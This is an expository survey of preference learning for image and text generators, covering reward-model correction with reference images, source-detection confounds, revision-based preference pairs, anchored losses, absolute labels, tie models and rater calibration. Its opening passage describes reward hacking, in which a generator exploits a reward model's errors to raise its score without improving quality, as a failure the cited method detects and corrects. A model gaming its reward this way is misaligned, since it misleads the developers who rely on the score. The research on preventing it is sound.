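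Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, use reference images to correct a reward model during training. They noticed that existing reward models give many high-quality reference images low scores. While GRPO trains Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3) to raise its PickScore, their method compares the average score of the generated images with that of the reference images. If the generated images score higher, the researchers suspect reward hacking, in which a generator exploits a reward model's errors to raise its score without producing better images. They then retrain the reward model to score the reference images above the generated ones.

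This barely changed the final PickScore (22.78 with the correction, 22.82 without it). But when 12 experts compared the images, they preferred the corrected version for image quality 70% of the time. The reference images evidently improved something that PickScore doesn't measure.

A second version replaces PickScore with DINO, a general-purpose vision model, and trains a small classifier on top of it to separate reference images from generated ones. Experts preferred the resulting images to the original SD3's for aesthetics in 72.4% of comparisons.

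Qwen-Image, a stronger generator, made the reference images in these experiments, eight for each prompt. *RealGen* (2025) reports that Qwen-Image often gives people overly smooth skin, so a reward model that learns to recognise Qwen-Image's pictures may reward smooth skin.

### Detecting the source instead of judging the quality

A reward model trained to separate two collections learns whatever distinguishes them, whether or not it has to do with quality. The log-ratio formula from Pukdee and colleagues shows how this can go wrong. Suppose that film grain and normal hands occur independently of each other, at these rates:

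| Feature | Photographs | Generated pictures | Score if present | Score if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film grain | 90% | 20% | log(0.9/0.2) = 1.50 | log(0.1/0.8) = −2.08 |
| Normal hand | 95% | 40% | log(0.95/0.4) = 0.87 | log(0.05/0.6) = −2.48 |

A grainy picture with six fingers scores 1.50 − 2.48 = −0.98, and a clean picture with a normal hand scores 0.87 − 2.08 = −1.21. The reward model therefore ranks the six-fingered picture higher. It has learned to take hands into account, but it gives grain slightly more weight because grain is the better clue to where a picture came from.

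Mao and colleagues used the same property to move SD3 towards anime or science-fiction styles, by supplying pictures in those styles as references. Their method works equally well for a style and for a standard of quality because it doesn't distinguish between them.

*RealGen* makes source detection the goal by rewarding a generator for images that AI-image detectors classify as real. Its images also scored well with GPT-5 and a detector called Effort, neither of which was used in training. The paper concludes that the generator learned realism in general and not just how to fool particular detectors. That is reasonable, but looking real is only one part of quality, since even a real photograph can be badly composed or show the wrong thing.

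The best evidence that trained judges rely on which system wrote an output comes from text. *Style over Substance* (2026) examines human preferences between descriptions of emotions written by seven AI systems. A simple classifier could identify the system from the text with 99.5% accuracy. Predicting the preferences from only the two descriptions' lengths and the names of their systems scored 65.8, almost the same as a trained judge that read the descriptions (66.5). When people chose against the usual ranking of the systems, trained judges still followed it in 63% to 80% of cases.

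Those data contained exceptions, in which a generally weaker system had written the better description. If every winner is a reference image and every loser a generated one, training never penalizes a model for relying on the source. *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications* (2025), a review, gives a similar warning about speech. Researchers can train one speech generator on real recordings and another on synthetic ones, and assume that the first always sounds better. The labels are reliable, but a model trained on them may learn the peculiarities of the two training sets.

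*Style over Substance* notes that clues to the source can correlate with real differences in quality, so removing all of them may also discard useful information.

### Photographs in a reward model's data

Another remedy is to have people compare photographs with generated images, instead of assuming the photographs are better. In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier datasets lacked good photographs to mark the upper end of quality. They collected such comparisons and trained a reward model on people's choices.

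The HPDv3 dataset contains 1.17 million comparisons among 1.08 million images. To build it, researchers collected photographs in 12 categories and kept the top 10% of each category, as scored by an automated aesthetic predictor, for a total of 57,759. A language model captioned these photographs, and generators made competing images from the captions. The dataset also includes images from older collections and from Midjourney. Between 9 and 19 people judged each pair, after passing a test that compared their choices with those of professional artists.

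Photographs widen the range of quality, so they can provide contrasts that the generated pictures lack. When nearly all the generated pictures of a woman with a cup have malformed hands, for example, a photograph can show a normal hand.

But the photographs don't set a meaningful zero point for the scores, because the loss still depends on the difference between two scores, although HPSv3 treats each score as uncertain and averages over its possible values. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length work on deep learning theory, describes a reward model as "not an absolute measurement device". On Ma and colleagues' benchmark, Stable Diffusion 2.0 averages −0.24 and Kolors, a newer generator, averages 10.55. The negative score doesn't mean that Stable Diffusion 2.0 falls just short of an acceptable level, since Ma and colleagues regard preference as subjective and gave their judges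 no fixed standard of acceptance.

A developer could set a zero point by shifting the scores so that the photographs average 0, much as the InstructGPT team did with its contractors' answers. A picture that scored −1.5 would then be 1.5 points below the photographs' average. The developer would still have to decide how low a score to accept, and for a prompt such as "a dragon reading a newspaper" there is no photograph to compare the picture with.

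It is also unclear how much the photographs improved the reward model, because Ma and colleagues tested different encoders and losses but didn't train a version without the photographs. HPSv3 predicts people's choices on the HPDv3 test set with 76.9% accuracy, compared with 65.6% for PickScore, but it is built on a much stronger vision-language model. When they trained a version on CLIP, the older kind of image encoder that PickScore uses, accuracy was only 63.5%.

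### Revising an answer instead of replacing it

For text, a stronger model can supply the good example. But if it writes a new answer, that answer will differ from the weak one in length, tone, layout and much else, and the trained model may learn any of these differences. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, by D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, proposes a method called CLAIR (contrastive learning from AI revisions), in which the stronger model revises the weak answer and changes as little as possible. The two versions form a preference pair, with the revision as the winner. In the paper's example, the revision keeps the outline of an answer about restaurants but corrects the number of restaurants in Paris from two to three.

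The researchers tested it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and used GPT-4-turbo to revise, judge or write answers. They built four datasets from the same prompts and trained on each with several losses, including two of their own, APO-zero and APO-down. The table shows the change in accuracy on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, averaged over 18 training checkpoints. Llama's accuracy before training was 41.45%. Overlap is the share of words and word pieces the two answers have in common.

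| Winner and loser | Overlap | Change with DPO (points) | Change with the best loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo's revision over Llama's answer (CLAIR) | 43% | −1.68 | +2.93 (APO-zero) |
| The better of two Llama answers over the worse | 39% | +0.56 | +1.60 (APO-down) |
| The better of two other models' answers over the worse | 18% | −0.74 | +0.64 (APO-down) |
| A new GPT-4-turbo answer over Llama's answer | 24% | −6.94 | +0.49 (SFT) |

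The first and last rows give the strongest evidence for revision. GPT-4-turbo wrote the winners in both rows, but revisions gave much better results than new answers with each of the two losses in the first row. The model trained on revisions with APO-zero gained 7.65 points at its best, although picking the best of 18 results on the test itself overstates the method's benefit.

CLAIR's lead over ordinary judged pairs is less consistent and depends on both the loss and the test. With DPO, training on the revisions worked less well than training on pairs of Llama's own answers on this version of the test, and about as well on a later version. On AlpacaEval 2, the largest gain was 7.63 points with Llama's own answers, compared with at most 5.08 points with revisions.

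Later work supports the reasoning behind CLAIR, though it uses pairs made without revision. *DCRM* (2025) found that the features distinguishing winners from losers in a dataset closely matched those the trained model picked up, whether or not they were relevant. The share of useful differences was largest when both answers came from the model being trained and a reward model ranked them. *More is Less* (2025) found that preferring GPT-4o's answers to the model's own worked badly for safety training. A simple classifier could easily tell the two kinds of answer apart, so the model could reduce the loss without learning anything about safety. The paper suggests that pairs work best when they are moderately hard to tell apart.

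If GPT-4-turbo overlooks a mistake when revising an answer, the mistake becomes an artifact shared by both versions, and comparing them teaches the model little about it. The model also picks up the reviser's habits. After training on revisions, Llama's answers on AlpacaEval grew by about 520 characters with APO-zero and about 970 with DPO.

### Losses that control the direction

DPO rewards a wider gap between the winner and the loser, whichever way their probabilities move, which is why likelihood displacement can go uncorrected. Anchored preference optimization (APO), from the same paper as CLAIR, is a family of losses that also specify a direction. Let r be an output's term in the DPO formula, β · log[π / π_ref], which is 0 at the start and positive if the output has become more likely. For a winner w and a loser l, the two main versions are

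APO-zero: −σ(r(w)) + σ(r(l))

APO-down: σ(r(w)) − σ(r(w) − r(l)).

APO-zero pushes the winner up and the loser down. APO-down pushes the winner down and the loser down further. Two outcomes with the same gap of 3 show how this differs from DPO:

| Outcome | r(w) | r(l) | DPO loss | APO-zero loss | APO-down loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner rises, loser falls | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0.05 | −0.64 | −0.14 |
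| Both fall | −2 | −5 | 0.05 | −0.11 | −0.83 |

Lower is better, so DPO is indifferent between these outcomes, APO-zero favours the first and APO-down the second.

Lowering a winner's probability makes sense if the model can already do better. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues give the example of a model whose answers usually deserve 9 out of 10 but which is trained on winners that deserve 8 and losers that deserve 6. The preference is correct, but making the winners more likely would make the model worse. The researchers therefore recommend APO-down when the winners are generally worse than the model's own answers, and APO-zero when the winners are generally better.

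Their results partly support this. On pairs from other models, whose winners mostly came from models weaker than Llama, the average change was +0.64 points with APO-down and −1.99 with APO-zero. On the revisions, which should be better than Llama's own answers, the change was +2.93 points with APO-zero and −5.22 with APO-down.

With new GPT-4-turbo answers as winners, the rule recommends APO-zero, but that method lowered scores by 2.72 points on average, while simply imitating the winners raised them by 0.49. Knowing that the winners were good didn't help when they differed from the losers in too many irrelevant ways. For pairs of Llama's own answers, the researchers recommend APO-zero because it had the highest peak score, but APO-down had the better average (1.60 points compared with 0.02).

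Other losses also control individual outputs, not only the gap between them. *Cal-DPO* (2024) calibrates the scores, aiming for a positive value for the winner and a negative one for the loser. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (2024) draws on noise-contrastive estimation, which relies mainly on sorting examples into two classes. Its methods accept numerical rewards as well as preference pairs, so a developer with ratings needn't reduce them to a winner and a loser.

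These losses control how probable an output becomes relative to the starting model. If most of a generator's pictures have malformed hands, a well-lit picture of a six-fingered hand may be better than its average picture. The rule then recommends APO-zero, which makes the six-fingered picture more likely. APO-down would make it less likely without determining what replaces it.

A developer can choose between the two just by comparing the winners with the model's own outputs. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest using a reward model to make the choice separately for each pair. But a reward model trained only on comparisons can't show whether a winner is good enough to be worth producing, so someone has to judge the winner on its own.

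## Absolute labels: ratings, accept-or-reject judgements and minimum standards

A judgement of a single output can supply the zero point that comparisons leave open. Suppose judges look at pictures of the woman with the cup one at a time and accept a picture of score r with probability

P(accept) = σ(r − t),

where t is their threshold. Picture C, with dull light and a normal hand, has a score of 0.3. If judges accept it half the time, then σ(0.3 − t) = 0.5, so t is 0.3. The rates for the two pictures with malformed hands follow from their scores.

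| Picture | Score r | r − t | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (good light, bad hand) | −2.2 | −2.5 | 8% |
| B (dull light, bad hand) | −2.7 | −3.0 | 5% |
| C (dull light, normal hand) | 0.3 | 0 | 50% |

Judges still prefer A to B 62% of the time, but they reject A 92% of the time. Adding 10 to every score would now also move the threshold, to 10.3. A developer can therefore set the threshold to 0 and read each score as how far an output is above or below the acceptable level.

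The threshold behaves like one more picture in the comparisons, and accepting a picture counts as a win over it. Labels on C alone can therefore locate A and B relative to the threshold, because comparisons already connect the three pictures. Pictures near the threshold are the most useful to label. A hundred independent judgements of C would estimate the threshold, t, with a standard error of about 0.2 points. A hundred judgements of A would give a standard error of nearly 0.4, since almost all of them would be rejections.

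The calculation assumes that judges are as consistent when they accept or reject as when they compare. If they were less consistent with single pictures, the acceptance rates of A and B would be closer to 50% than the formula predicts. Labelling a few pictures of different quality would show whether this happens.

### Earlier searches for a zero

Psychologists met the same problem in measuring what people value. In *The Rational Origin for Measuring Subjective Values* (1957), Louis Thurstone and Lyle Jones proposed having people compare pairs of gifts as well as single gifts. Their method assumes that two gifts together are worth the sum of their separate values. Suppose comparisons of single gifts give scores of 1, 0.5 and 2, and each true value is the score plus the same unknown constant c. The first two gifts together are worth 1.5 + 2c, and the third is worth 2 + c. If people choose the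 first two together as often as the third, c must be 0.5. The constant doesn't cancel, because it counts twice on one side and once on the other. The values of pictures don't add up in this way, since two pictures with six-fingered hands can't replace one good picture.

Bockenholt (2004), in *Comparative judgments as an alternative to ratings*, presents three statistical methods that may locate the zero.

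Survey researchers face this problem in best–worst scaling, also called MaxDiff, in which people see a few items at a time and pick the best and the worst. A respondent who dislikes every item can give the same answers as one who likes them all. Orme (2009), in *Using Calibration Questions to Obtain Absolute Scaling in MaxDiff*, created an extreme case. He had 150 Democratic-leaning Americans judge 30 political proposals. He then gave new respondents either the 15 most popular or the 15 least popular, and tried to recover the original scores of all 30.

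For each list, one group of respondents also rated five of the proposals on a scale from "extremely bad" to "extremely good". Orme treated the boundary between the third and fourth points of this scale as an extra item with a score fixed at zero. A proposal beat this item if it was rated above the boundary and lost to it otherwise. The other groups first named the best and worst policies they could think of, then either rated these policies along with the five proposals or compared them with proposals from the list.

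| How respondents anchored the scores | Fit with the original scores (R²) |
|---|---|
| Rated five proposals | 0.70 |
| Rated their own best and worst policies, then five proposals | 0.83 |
| Compared their own best and worst policies with proposals | 0.91 |

A perfect fit would be 1, but random halves of the first group matched each other at only 0.96.

The plain ratings did worst because they were partly relative. Respondents who saw only popular proposals gave their favourite an average of 3.98 out of 5, and those who saw only unpopular ones gave theirs 3.99. A judge who has spent an hour looking at images of six-fingered hands might likewise give the best of them a 4. Comparisons with an outside standard separated the groups much better. When respondents compared their favourite with the best policy they had thought of themselves, 70% of those who saw unpopular proposals preferred their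 own, compared with 25% of those who saw popular ones.

Orme's employer, Sawtooth Software, makes survey software, and opinions about policies may behave differently from judgements of visible defects. Still, the experiment is a reason to show raters some clearly good and clearly bad examples before they start. This adds little time to rating, whereas best–worst questions can take about three times as long to answer as rating scales, according to Quirk's, a market-research magazine.

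### Reward models trained on ratings

A reward model can learn to predict ratings directly. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) tested this against training on comparisons, using the same prompts and answers for both. Three to five annotators per prompt rated two answers on several qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness. They then chose the better answer, said how much better it was, and explained why. The researchers trained versions of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on these data and tested them on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known winners.

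| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Comparisons, direction only | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength of preference | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |

Models trained on ratings did about as well on RewardBench as models trained on comparisons, even though the benchmark tests only whether a model orders two answers correctly. Their scores are also easier to interpret, because most fall between 0 (not helpful) and 4 (perfectly helpful). Scores from the team's best comparison-trained model ranged from −33.5 to 2.65 on the RewardBench answers, and no score marked the threshold for an acceptable answer. Wang and colleagues recommend rating-trained models for selecting SFT data because a developer can discard every answer below a fixed score.

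Comparisons added detail to the ratings. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. But the annotators saw both answers while rating them, so their ratings may have been partly relative, like those in Orme's study.

The annotators could also answer "Neither response is valid" when both answers were so bad that choosing a winner was pointless. Wang and colleagues excluded these judgements from the preference data. They also dropped prompts on which annotators disagreed widely or on average had no preference, leaving 7,118 pairs. Such careful labels are expensive because each pair took several people, two sets of ratings, a comparison and a written reason.

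The reward model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives every answer a probability for each whole-number rating from 1 to 9. The predicted chance that the chosen answer wins is the chance that a rating drawn for it is higher than one drawn for the rejected answer. The scores still aren't absolute, because a model trained only on comparisons shifts each chosen answer towards 9 and each rejected one towards 1, even when both are bad.

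The paper's remedy is to label each answer in a pair as bad (1 to 3), normal (4 to 6) or good (7 to 9). If both answers are bad, the training objective gives credit only when both ratings fall between 1 and 3 and the chosen answer has the higher one. Ratings of 3 and 1 get credit, but ratings of 8 and 2 don't, even though they put the answers in the right order. For pictures A and B, such a label would record that A is better and that neither is good.

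The researchers tested this on role-playing conversations, using 500 prompts with five to ten answers each. The reward models in the table were trained on role-play data mixed with an equal amount of general data that had no quality labels.

| Reward model | Top-scoring answer is good | Lowest-scoring answer is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 51.2% | 86.0% |
| Bradley–Terry with a margin | 53.4% | 87.2% |
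| Nine-point model, comparisons only | 54.1% | 87.8% |
| Nine-point model with quality labels | 55.8% | 89.9% |

The labels helped by only about two points, and in nearly half the cases the top-scoring answer still wasn't good. Results on general benchmarks were mixed. For the 32B model, accuracy rose from 66.1% to 67.3% on questions with checkable answers but fell from 91.3% to 88.9% on RewardBench. The paper suggests that noisy labels may be the cause, because an AI system labelled the general data, with only simple manual corrections. Having people label answers for a particular use would cost more, and the role-play set alone had 31,000 labelled examples.

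The threshold found with picture C applies only to pictures of the woman with the cup, because each prompt's scores have their own arbitrary constant. If judges also compared answers to different prompts, a single threshold could serve all the prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) found that comparisons across prompts also produced better reward models than comparisons within prompts. The judgements came from an existing reward model, not from people, so it remains open whether people can reliably compare answers as different as a limerick and a tax explanation.

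### Why a tie doesn't mean that both are bad

A tie button is much cheaper than a set of ratings, but it doesn't supply a zero. Two classic extensions of the Bradley–Terry model show why. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) gives the formulas for the first, which Rao and Kupper published in 1967. With d for the difference between the two scores and θ for a constant above 1,

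P(A wins) = σ(d − log θ)

P(A wins or ties) = σ(d + log θ).

The second, which Davidson published in 1970, makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of e^r for the two candidates. Unlike Rao and Kupper's model, it keeps the Bradley–Terry odds among votes that aren't ties. In both models, the chance of a tie depends only on the difference between the two candidates' scores.

The scores of pictures A and B differ by 0.5. With θ at 2, Rao and Kupper's formulas give A 45% of the votes, B 23%, and ties 32%. Two pictures with the same lighting as A and B but normal hands would score 0.8 and 0.3, also 0.5 apart, so they would tie just as often. Accept-or-reject labels would distinguish the two pairs. The last column uses the threshold of 0.3 and assumes that judges decide on each picture independently.

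| Pair | Score difference | Ties | Both rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, malformed hands | 0.5 | 32% | 88% |
| Same lighting, normal hands | 0.5 | 32% | 19% |

*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* found that one tie constant was not enough to describe chatbot votes, so it let the constant vary from pair to pair. This more flexible model describes more accurately which chatbots tie often, but it doesn't show whether they tie on good answers or bad ones.

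Asking raters how much better the winner is doesn't show whether it is good, because a bad answer can beat nonsense by as much as an excellent answer beats a good one. A separate "both are bad" button takes no more effort to use than a tie button, and it records that both answers are bad, which neither a tie nor a strength of preference can show.

### Training on accept-or-reject labels

Some methods train a model directly on labels for single outputs. The best known is Kahneman–Tversky optimization, which *KTO* (2024) introduced. It takes its name from two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses. As in DPO, training measures each output's movement from the reference model, r = log[π / π_ref]. With equal weights on both kinds of label, the losses that *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) gives for the method are

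accepted output: 1 − σ(β · (r − z₀))

rejected output: 1 − σ(β · (z₀ − r)),

where z₀ is a reference point that reflects how far the model as a whole has moved.

If z₀ is 0, β is 0.1 and a judge has rejected picture A, the loss for A starts at 0.500. It falls to 0.483 if the model halves A's probability and rises to 0.517 if the model doubles it, regardless of B's probability. Under DPO, by contrast, making A more likely can reduce the loss, because A was preferred to B.

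If the judge rejects both A and B, the accept-or-reject labels don't record that A has better light, so training treats the two pictures alike. A rejection also doesn't show the model what to draw instead, so the training data must include some accepted pictures.

*KTO* reports that its method matched or beat preference-based methods in its experiments, even though it learned only from a yes-or-no signal. Such labels are easy to collect, since a judge needs only one output and gives one answer. But they may not be absolute judgements, because a developer who has only a preference dataset can mark every chosen output as accepted and every rejected one as unacceptable. Picture A would then count as accepted because it beat B, and training would make the six-fingered hand more likely. Good results on labels converted this way are evidence for the loss function, but not for absolute judgements.

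### When both answers are rated low

In *DPL* (2025), a paper from the NAACL language-technology conference, Nath, Volozin and colleagues try to keep both kinds of information. They argue that common preference methods can fail to learn the "baseline desirability" of answers, especially when both answers in a pair have low ratings. They note that GPT-4 rated the two answers equally in about 17% of UltraFeedback's pairs, though this figure is the share of near-ties, not of pairs in which both answers are bad.

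Diverse Preference Learning (DPL) combines three terms in one loss. The first makes the model imitate the chosen answer, the second widens the gap between the chosen and rejected answers, and the third makes the rejected answer less likely. Ratings on a ten-point scale determine the weight of each term.

| Ratings of the two answers | Imitate the chosen answer | Widen the gap | Suppress the rejected answer |
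|---|---|---|---|
| Both 7 or higher, not equal | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One 7 or higher, the other below 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both below 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The approach in the last row avoids the main danger of imitating the less bad answer. With ratings of 2 for A and 1 for B, the model wouldn't learn to copy A's extra finger. But the loss would suppress only B and wouldn't directly discourage A, although A's rating shows that it is poor too.

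The researchers trained Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, and compared two versions of DPL with KTO, SimPO and ORPO. The last two are preference losses that need no reference model. For the first two columns of results, GPT-4o picked the best of the six systems' answers, with ties shared. The last column gives win rates against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training | UltraFeedback prompts | Summaries | AlpacaEval 2 |
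|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 9.4% | 8.8% | 9.2% |
| SimPO | 13.2% | 13.4% | 10.9% |
| ORPO | 13.3% | 12.5% | 11.2% |
| KTO | 17.1% | 15.2% | 14.0% |
| DPL, length-normalised version | 17.7% | 13.7% | 14.4% |
| DPL, odds-ratio version | 21.3% | 22.9% | 16.2% |

KTO beat both pairwise losses here, which supports the earlier claim for it, and the odds-ratio version of DPL beat KTO. The summary data had no quality ratings, so Nath and colleagues used annotators' confidence in their choices instead, but a person can be very confident that one terrible summary is better than another. DPL's lead over KTO was still larger on summaries than on UltraFeedback. Much of that lead may therefore come from how the loss combines its terms rather than from the absolute labels.

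Leaving out the equally rated pairs lowered the odds-ratio version's win rates by about 2 points on average, measured with a separate reward model. That test removed good and bad ties together, so it doesn't show what the model learned from pairs in which both answers were poor. Where ratings already exist, as in UltraFeedback, the method needs only two cut-off points.

### A minimum standard for the winner

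A developer can also use absolute judgements to decide which comparisons to keep. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this for models that answer questions about images. Strong AI models write a checklist for each question and divide it into essential and additional points. The model in training produces several answers, and an AI judge scores each one 0, 0.5 or 1 on every point.

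An answer can win a pair only if it earns full credit on most of the essential points, with at most one partial credit. The loser must fail an essential point outright or earn only partial credit on at least two. Their total scores must also differ by a set margin. If "the hand has five fingers" were an essential point, neither A nor B could win a pair, and C could win against either.

The researchers tried the method on Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct and averaged three tests of questions about diagrams, charts and science.

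| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 81.14 |
| DPO, pairs selected by outcome | 75.82 |
| DPO, pairs selected by checklist | 82.69 |

Outcome-based selection relies on a coarse signal, such as whether the final answer is correct, so it can pass an answer with faulty reasoning. This may be why it did harm here. The checklist method improved the model by 1.55 points, but it also set requirements for the loser, the margin and how many times an answer could appear. These results don't show how much the winner's minimum standard contributed.

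The standard also works only if the model sometimes meets it. If 50% of a generator's pictures pass, eight attempts will almost always include a possible winner, but if only 5% pass, they will include one about a third of the time. The filter therefore removes the most data where the generator is worst, and the developer has to find winners elsewhere, for example among photographs or revised answers. The method doesn't need a person to compare each pair, but it takes substantial computation because several models draft each checklist, another prompt merges the drafts, and the judge scores every answer three times.

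Declining to answer can meet the standard. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) gave four language models legal questions and retrieved passages, some of which lacked the necessary evidence. An AI judge labelled each answer separately, and a fixed rule turned the labels into preferences. When the evidence was missing, only an answer that said so could win. Two invented answers therefore tied, even if one sounded much more plausible, and the researchers discarded the pair.

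When the evidence was present, the rule was weaker. It compared answers first on whether they attempted the question, then on support from the passages, then on correctness, then on completeness, and the first difference decided the winner. So a partly supported answer could beat an unsupported one without being correct. Labeling outputs individually doesn't guarantee good winners if a developer uses the labels only to rank.

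Of 3,600 possible comparisons, 1,220 produced a winner. The labels were fairly stable. Of the pairs rebuilt from other AI judges' labels, 91.7% kept the same winner, only 1.2% reversed it, and most of the rest presumably became ties. The researchers had to balance the lengths of winners and losers, because a refusal is usually much shorter than an attempted answer and a model could learn to prefer shorter responses.

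### Raters who use the scale differently

The main objection to absolute labels is that raters use scales differently and, like Arena's voters, may reject more as time goes on.

Reference outputs can correct part of this. Suppose one rater gives a reference picture 4 and picture A 2, while another gives them 3 and 1. Their ratings differ, but both place A two points below the reference. If the developer has chosen a barely acceptable picture as the reference, both raters have rejected A. Repeating the same few references in every batch requires only a few extra ratings per rater and lets the developer see when standards drift. References don't settle disagreements about what matters, such as whether an extra finger is worse than poor lighting.

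Combining ratings with comparisons addresses the objection more fully, because comparisons don't require a shared scale. Zhao and colleagues did this with Chinese paintings and fitted the scores in two ways, one of which used Davidson's model for ties. With ratings as anchors, the two sets of scores showed no statistically significant difference in any of the 15 combinations of category and quality. Without anchors, that was true of only eight, so the tie model evidently couldn't replace them.

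Wang and colleagues' results suggest the same, since their best reward model was trained on ratings and then on comparisons. But on a benchmark that tests ordering, it scored only 0.7 points higher than a model trained on ratings alone.

The painting study used about 12 times as many comparisons as ratings. To label thousands more paintings, Zhao and colleagues had an AI model compare each new painting with only ten from a reference pool of 50. This took about 31,000 comparisons, instead of the 4.5 million needed to compare every pair. A model trained on the resulting scores produced rankings with an average rank correlation of 0.709 with the experts' rankings, up from 0.504.

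The converted scores also use a 1-to-5 scale, but they are no longer tied to the experts' standard, because the formula always gives the lowest-ranked painting in a collection about 1.2 and the highest-ranked about 4.8. A collection of ruined paintings would receive the same range of scores as a collection of masterpieces, unless someone rated a few paintings individually.
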